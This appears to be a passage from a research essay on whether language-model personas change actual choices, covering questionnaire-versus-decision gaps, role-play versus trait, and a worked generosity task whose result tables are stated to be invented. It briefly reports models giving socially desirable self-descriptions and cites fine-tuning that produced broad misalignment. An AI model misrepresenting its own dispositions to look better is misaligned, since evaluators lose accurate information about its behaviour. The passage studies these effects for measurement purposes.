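Each model's result is an average over three runs. People had a gap of 0.445, which corresponds to a typical difference of about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale. Eleven of the 14 models had larger gaps. The table shows a selection, along with the scores for neuroticism.

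| | Gap | Neuroticism, questionnaire | Neuroticism, decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.445 | 2.82 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.189 | 3.00 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.283 | 2.55 | 3.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.505 | 2.22 | 2.93 |
| GLM-5 | 1.789 | 1.08 | 3.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.834 | 1.89 | 3.56 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.170 | 1.36 | 2.95 |

People's average questionnaire and decision scores differ by at most 0.18 on any trait, so the human gap must come mainly from individual deviations that cancel out in the average. The models instead deviate in the same direction, with 13 of the 14 scoring lower on neuroticism in the questionnaire than in their decisions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to give socially desirable answers.

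Part of the difference may come from the conversion. Each judge score is converted to an average over a range of people, so even very calm choices can hardly produce a decision score as extreme as GLM-5's self-rating of 1.08. A model that describes itself in extreme terms will therefore have a sizeable gap almost regardless of its choices.

Qwen3-1.7B's midpoint answers have the opposite effect. Its five questionnaire scores all lie between 3.00 and 3.17, and its gap of 0.189 is less than half the human gap. By the formula, a respondent who answered 3 to every question and whose decisions matched the human average on every trait would have a gap of 0.196, almost the same as Qwen's, despite having no distinctive traits. A small gap is evidence of consistency only if the model's scores also change when its persona changes.

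### What assigned personas changed

Yang and colleagues tested this by assigning each model a high and a low persona for every Big Five trait, with target scores of 4 and 2. They measured how far, on average, the questionnaire and decision scores were from the target. A model that ignored its persona and stayed at 3 would be 1 point away on both measures. Qwen3-1.7B was 0.94 away on the questionnaire and 0.92 away in its decisions, so it had hardly responded to the personas.

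In 12 of the 14 models, the questionnaire answers were closer to the target than the decisions were, but the size of the gap varied widely. It was large for some models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.12 against 0.55) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.19 against 0.56), and negligible for others, such as GPT-4o (0.48 against 0.49).

These results are more favourable to personas than the null results from the card game. Decision scores were about half a point from the target, which suggests that most of the models adjusted their decisions, though not precisely. Precision is also easier on the questionnaire, because a persona doesn't specify how many points out of 99 its character would give. A model that gives too many is scored as failing to follow the persona.

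### Style in the explanation

The judge reads the explanation as well as the number, so style can affect the decision score. In the cup example, the second prompt asks about the model's "specific requirements regarding artistic aesthetics", which encourages it to sound artistic.

Other research supports this concern. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five LLM judges on pairs of responses with identical content, one in plain prose and one with headings, lists and similar formatting. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges preferred it 73–97% of the time. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) found that writing style also influenced judges' assessments of scientific ideas. Neither paper's result concerns personality, and the first did not test GPT-5.4 as a judge, so the size of the effect in ActTraitBench is unknown.

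Fluent writing may have swayed the human raters as well as the judge, because both read the same explanations, so their close agreement doesn't rule out a bias toward style. The explanations are still useful because they can indicate the motive for a choice. Giving 60 points to a struggling colleague shows compassion if the stated reason is to help, and less if it is to get a favour in return. A researcher could keep the explanations and test for the effect of style by pairing one number with several explanations that give the same reason in different tones. If the score changes with the tone, the number alone would be a safer measure.

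### Reflection and better acting

Yang and colleagues narrowed the gap by making the model reflect before deciding. It had to state its personality traits, say which of them the situation involved, and plan how to act consistently with them. This reduced the average gap from 1.13 to 0.89 and helped 12 of 13 models, although each model was run only once.

This may have made the models better at acting out the persona. Hidden scoring is meant to prevent the model from working out which trait the situation tests, but in the second step the model is told to do so. In a comparison on seven models, a simple reminder of the persona reduced the gap by 0.33, most of the 0.42 reduction from the full procedure. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning slightly increased the gap.

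Letting the models see their own questionnaire answers had an even larger effect, lowering the average gap for the same seven models from 0.89 to 0.42, slightly below the human figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap fell from 1.83 to 0.35. Yang and colleagues suggest that the shared conversation may reveal what they are measuring or prime the decision, so the smaller gap doesn't show that Gemini's personality became more coherent. They kept the questionnaire and the decision separate in their main results.

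Reflection could still be useful if going through the three steps before every payment makes a purchasing agent's payments more cautious, as the firm wanted. Showing this would require evidence from actual payments, because a smaller gap in ActTraitBench could come from a different number, a more suitable explanation or both.

### When the sacrifice is part of the role

A sceptic could accept every control so far and still reject the distinction between performing a trait and having one. A language model produces only text, including the command that transfers the generous agent's 20 searches, and it may write that command because that is how a story about a generous agent continues. Generous characters make sacrifices, so a model that plays one well will make them too, and a larger sacrifice only makes the performance more convincing. Sturgeon and colleagues cite a 2023 argument by Shanahan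 and colleagues that we should understand the behaviour of dialogue agents as role-play, which would include their costly choices.

The best reply is that having a trait depends only on how a model tends to choose, not on what produces the tendency. If the role governs the model's choices in tasks it never trained on, whether it must give up a little or a lot, and when nothing marks the choice as a test of generosity, then the role predicts what the model will do just as a trait would. A warm answer on a questionnaire doesn't support such a prediction. The other agent also receives the searches whether or not the model is playing a role.

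But a model's generosity may depend on one sentence in the prompt, which a developer can delete or a user can contradict, whereas a generous person who changes jobs usually stays fairly generous. This limits the prediction but doesn't refute it. A firm that controls the prompt and has tested the agent under it can rely on the agent being generous under that prompt, but can't assume that the underlying model is generous.

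### What lies beneath the role

The belief study by Sturgeon and colleagues gives some idea of how deeply a model can take on a role. They draw on the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between a model that merely plays a role and one that has realised it. They challenged the models' claims and also asked questions whose answers depended on those claims, to see whether the models would reason from them.

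They also tried a more thorough method, Open Character Training. Another model uses a short text about the character's voice and worldview to write answers in character. The model being trained learns to prefer these answers to its own out-of-character ones, then trains on the character's descriptions of itself. The table compares the methods on Llama 3.3 70B. The first column shows how far false claims moved in the model's activations, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones.

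| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful advice, leading to broad misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced a convincing character, with 98% of identity questions answered in character, but only a little commitment to the character's false beliefs. These models defended 14% of the false claims their character would have believed and 0.5% of similar false claims the character would have rejected. With Open Character Training, the figures were 62% and 13.5%.

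The last two rows show similar behaviour but different activations. That comparison is rough, because the misaligned models faced different claims and the two shifts appear to come from different layers of the network. Behaviour and activations do agree to some extent in the ordinary fine-tuned models, which tended to defend a claim more often when the probe placed it nearer to "true" (correlation 0.21).

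Sturgeon and colleagues describe belief as layered. A model can state a claim, defend it, reason from it and represent it as true. Generosity could have similar layers. A model might talk generously, give something up once, do the same in unrelated tasks, and continue after the persona prompt is removed. The belief study suggests that success at the first layer is weak evidence of success at the others, and that the training method matters a great deal. This is only an analogy, because the models gave up nothing by standing by a claim about the aether.

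The study also leaves the sceptic's last point open, because the researchers kept the persona's system prompt in place when they tested the models trained with ordinary fine-tuning and Open Character Training. The results therefore don't show whether the characters would persist without it. The models that Kaplan trained on harmful medical advice changed their answers with no persona in the prompt, so training can produce tendencies that don't depend on prompting a persona. To find out whether this is true of generosity, a researcher could train a generous persona into a model, remove every mention of it from the prompt, and measure the indifference price again.

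## Turning a style task into a choice task: a worked example

Researchers can rule out rival explanations more easily while designing a task than after collecting the data. A weak test of generosity might use the prompt "You are a generous colleague. Would you help a teammate?" A model would almost certainly say yes with this persona, and probably without it too. In Andric's study of altruism, all 24 models favoured altruism on a word-association test, and 42% scored close to the maximum. Those scores didn't predict how often a model chose the altruistic option.

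### Rebuilding the item

Helping a teammate could mean encouraging her, giving her advice or doing half her work. To name the behaviour, the researcher picks one action that software can record, in this case sending her a block of four web searches. The item becomes "A teammate has asked for four of your searches. Do you send them?" The answer now refers to a specific action, but the model still has no other use for the searches.

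**The competing task.** Suppose the model's assignment is a report that answers ten questions about a town's history, and each answer takes one search. The researcher should invent the town and write the pages that the searches return, so that the model can't answer from memory. The prompt in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* set a goal for the whole team. The researcher should avoid this, because sharing would then be part of the model's job.

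**Set a price list.** The teammate always asks for four searches, and the researcher varies how many the model has when she asks.

| Searches available | Searches left after sending four | Questions the model can't answer (the cost) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10 | 0 |
| 13 | 9 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 |

Economists often vary the benefit to the recipient instead. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) includes dictator games in which each token given away is worth either two tokens or half a token to the recipient. A model that gives more when its gift doubles in value may be responding to the larger combined payoff. In this example, the teammate gains the same four searches every time, so only the model's own loss changes.

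Some models may help less than half the time even when helping loses them nothing. Their indifference price would be below zero, and measuring it would require rewarding them for helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested a small bonus for sharing, which increased sharing among models that had shared little.

**The loss counts against the model's own task.** If the model sends the searches, the software reduces the model's budget, and the model has to finish the report with what is left. In separate runs, the researcher asks the model how many questions it could still answer after sending four searches, to check that its answer accounts for the loss.

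The researcher should also compare how many questions the model answers with and without the persona when it keeps all its searches. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that personas consistently made models less accurate at following strict instructions, although they improved most models' overall task scores. If a generous persona also makes the model less thorough in its report, the model may send searches because it is neglecting its assignment.

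The score is hidden in an action log. The request arrives partway through the assignment, among routine messages, and only a logged transfer counts.

A missing transfer could mean the model was unable to make one. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* separated inability from unwillingness by automating one side of the exchange. When software answered every request for information, groups of GPT-5-mini agents achieved 95% of what perfect play would, so they could do the work. When software made the requests and the agents decided whether to answer, the groups achieved 19%. In the search task, the researcher can script the teammate's request and add control runs in which the user tells the model to send the searches.

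The designer also writes **disguised parallel versions** of the task. In one, the model is a translator with a limited number of dictionary look-ups. In another, it schedules laboratory samples with limited machine hours. Each version keeps the ten pieces of work, the four budgets and the request for four units, but changes the story and the wording.

Irrelevant details should be the same in all arms or balanced across them, because they can change a persona's measured effect. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between two investment funds for a user who either liked or disliked risk. The prompt stated that the user had no colour preference and that the brochure colours were random. On average, the persona changed the share of choices for the riskier fund by 95 percentage points when that fund had the vivid brochure, but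 by only 69.5 points when the other fund had it. Three of the five models accounted for this gap.

### The four arms

An arm is a group of runs with the same system prompt. The redesigned task has four:

| Arm | System prompt |
|---|---|
| No persona | "You are a colleague on a research team." |
| Generous persona | "You are a generous colleague on a research team." |
| Selfish persona | "You are a selfish colleague on a research team." |
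| Voice only | "You are a colleague on a research team. Write your messages as a generous colleague would, but make every decision as you otherwise would." |

Each comparison isolates something different:

- **Generous persona and no persona:** how much the persona changes helping, for whatever reason.
- **Selfish persona and no persona:** whether a persona can also reduce helping. If both personas increase it, having a persona matters more than which trait it names.
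- **Generous and selfish personas:** the effect of changing one word.
- **Voice only and no persona:** whether writing in a generous voice changes the choice.
- **Generous persona and voice only:** what the persona adds to the choice beyond the voice.

Three of these arms have precedents. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) ran trust games with unspecified, selfish and unselfish personas, and collected about 600 to 700 responses per model and persona in the single-round version. In the dictator game study, Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison of generous and selfish personas with eight other pairs of prompts, which changed the sum of money, the wording of the task or the adjectives. They found a similar pattern.

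The no-persona arm matters because a model's ordinary behaviour often fits the persona already. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models play characters from 40 stories. At 3,846 decision points they removed the persona, kept the character's name, location and memories, and let the model choose again. An LLM judge rated how forcefully the character acted each time on a five-level scale. In about three-quarters of the decisions they analysed, the choice without the persona was within the range that suited the character. The persona both changed the level and kept it within that range in only 7% to 18% of decisions, depending on the model. The scale is coarse, so the judge may have missed smaller changes. Characters that described their traits more accurately in interviews weren't more likely to act differently because of their persona.

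The generous prompt should name the trait without telling the model what to do about the cost. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used altruism prompts that included advice to benefit others "regardless of the cost or inconvenience to the person taking the action". This suited the paper's aim of finding a direction in the model's activations that separates altruistic from self-interested answers. In the search task, the same words would tell the model what to choose at every cost level. Even if the prompt uses only the word "generous", none of the four arms can fully separate obedience to the prompt from the trait.

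Some evidence suggests that a model's emotional tone can vary independently of its choices, as the voice-only arm requires. In the dictator game study, Zhang and colleagues identified features in Llama-3.1-8B's activations that differed between the generous and selfish prompts. Some promoted words about strategy, such as "split" or "zero", and others promoted emotional words, such as "hate" or "fun". Changing the strategy features substantially altered how much the model gave, while changing the emotional ones had little effect. This result comes from one small model in one game, but it makes the voice-only arm reasonable to try.

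### Invented results for two models

The figures below are invented. Each percentage is how often the model sent the searches in 200 trials of one version of the task. The two models have identical results without a persona.

| Cost in unanswered questions | No persona (both models) | Model A, generous persona | Model B, generous persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 96% | 97% |
| 1 | 50% | 52% | 84% |
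| 2 | 29% | 31% | 62% |
| 4 | 8% | 9% | 27% |

When the model can help without leaving a question unanswered, the persona raises helping by 26 percentage points in model A and 27 in model B. A researcher who tested only this condition would pass both models. When helping means leaving one question unanswered, the effect falls to 2 points in model A but rises to 34 in model B. Model A's persona does make the model send more searches that it doesn't need, but there is no sign that it makes the model give up more of its own work.

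To estimate each indifference price, we can draw a straight line between the two costs on either side of 50%:

- **No persona:** helping is exactly 50% at a cost of 1, so the price is 1.0.
- **Model A:** helping falls 21 points between costs of 1 and 2, from 52% to 31%. It reaches 50% after the first 2 of those points, so the price is 1 + 2/21, or about 1.1.
- **Model B:** helping falls 35 points between costs of 2 and 4, from 62% to 27%. It reaches 50% after 12 of those points, so the price is 2 + 2 × 12/35, or about 2.7.

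The persona therefore raises the price by about 0.1 questions in model A and 1.7 in model B. With 200 trials per cell, each price has a margin of error of about 0.3 questions, so model A's increase could easily be chance. The logistic regression used earlier for indifference prices would fit model A poorly, because it would smooth over the sudden drop between costs of 0 and 1.

We can also calculate a 95% interval for the persona's effect at a single cost. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of helping with and without the persona, and n is the number of trials in each cell, the standard error of the difference is:

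SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference. At a cost of 2:

- **Model A:** SE = √(0.31 × 0.69/200 + 0.29 × 0.71/200) = 0.046. The effect is 2 points, with an interval of about −7 to +11.
- **Model B:** SE = √(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.29 × 0.71/200) = 0.047. The effect is 33 points, with an interval of about 24 to 42.

The interval for model A's effect includes 0 but extends to 11 points. Averaging the effects at costs of 1, 2 and 4 gives a tighter estimate of 1.7 points, with an interval of about −3 to +6. The same formula can compare the two personas. At a cost of 2, model B's rate of helping is 31 points higher than model A's, with an interval of about 22 to 40.

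This formula relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. For yes-or-no results, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals performed best in small samples. Using Wilson intervals here barely changes the results, giving −7 to +11 for model A and 23 to 42 for model B.

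A bigger problem is that 200 trials of one version mostly provide evidence about that version. A researcher could spread the trials over several versions, but trials of the same version still wouldn't be independent. If their similarity tripled the variance, as it did at worst in Kaplan's data, model A's interval would widen to about −14 to +18 and model B's to about 17 to 49. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites research showing that the usual corrections for grouped data underestimate uncertainty when there are few groups, so ten versions with 20 trials each are better than two with 100 each.

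### How model B could still fail

Model B's results look like generosity, but results from the parallel versions or the voice-only arm could still undermine that interpretation. The next table shows three possible sets of results, also invented, for model B at a cost of 2, with 200 trials per cell.

| Possible result | Version | No persona | Generous persona | Voice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both checks | Searches | 29% | 62% | 31% |
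| | Machine hours | 31% | 60% | 33% |
| Fails when reworded | Searches | 29% | 62% | 31% |
| | Machine hours | 31% | 34% | 32% |
| Voice matches persona | Searches | 29% | 62% | 60% |
| | Machine hours | 31% | 60% | 59% |

**The effect nearly disappears when the task is reworded.** The persona adds 33 points in the search version but only 3 in the machine-hours version. This 30-point difference has an interval of about 17 to 43, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Averaging the two versions would give an effect of 18 points, which describes neither. The researcher can claim that the persona changes how model B shares searches in this story, but not that it makes the model generous.

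*The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) suggests that this failure could be common. It used three investigation games with the same actions, stages and resource limits but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a murder. Over 1,890 sessions with three models and ten personas, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in behaviour as the persona did. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that describing the same prisoner's dilemma differently could change how often models cooperated.

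A new story doesn't always change the result, though. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) took a game in which players contribute tokens to a shared pool and reframed it as a community project. A large Llama model still cooperated heavily, and o1-mini still tended to keep its tokens, though it contributed somewhat more than before. The researchers ran the new version only once, so this evidence is limited.

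Passing the rewording check isn't conclusive either. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, persona effects carried over between stories when the persona's description contained words that matched the available actions. Removing those words from one such persona made its behaviour 95% less consistent across stories. A persona that "always shares what she has" would probably increase helping in every version of the search task, because that phrase is effectively an instruction to make the transfer.

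**The voice-only arm matches the persona arm.** In the search version, model B helps 62% of the time with the persona and 60% with the voice alone. The 2-point difference has an interval of about −8 to +12. The voice alone adds 31 points to the no-persona rate. Perhaps the model writes "Of course, happy to help!" and then makes the transfer to stay consistent with its message. The researcher could test this by requiring the model to accept or decline the request through a tool before it writes anything.

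Another explanation is that the character influenced the model's decision, despite the instruction to choose as it otherwise would. Ren and colleagues found that such instructions are often ineffective. They changed a simulated user's attitude to risk and checked whether unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case, changed too. When the prompt stated that the user had no preference on the unrelated matter, the choice still shifted by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of test cases, depending on the model, compared with at most 3.6% when the prompt stated a definite preference. Models often reported the lack of preference correctly and still let the attitude to risk influence the choice, so asking model B whether it understood the voice-only instruction wouldn't show whether the character had influenced its decision.

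A match between the two arms therefore shows that the experiment failed to separate voice from trait, not that the voice caused the choice. A better follow-up would vary voice and trait independently. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) did something similar by treating personality, role and an emotional or rational style as separate parts of the prompt. In the search task, one prompt could describe a generous colleague who writes curtly, while another describes a colleague who writes warmly but doesn't mention generosity. The warm voice isn't responsible if only the curt, generous colleague gives up answers to help, but it probably is if only the warm colleague does.

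### A checklist for published trait tasks

Weak validity is common in tests of language models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area, and that only about half discussed validity at all. It provides a general checklist, which researchers can also use to assess existing benchmarks, and recommends publishing the answers with an explanation for every item skipped. The questions below are specific to tasks that claim to measure a trait:

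1. Does the score come from a recorded choice, without credit for tone or explanation?
2. What does the model give up by choosing in character, and does it try to keep that thing when it has no persona?
3. Did the researchers test several costs, including some above and below the indifference price?
4. Is there a no-persona arm with the same facts and payoffs?
5. Does the persona prompt avoid describing the scored choice or what to do about its cost?
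6. Did the researchers vary the voice separately from the trait?
7. Does the effect appear in several differently worded versions, and do the intervals allow for differences between them?
8. Does the paper report refusals, failed actions and misunderstood payoffs separately from decisions not to act in character?
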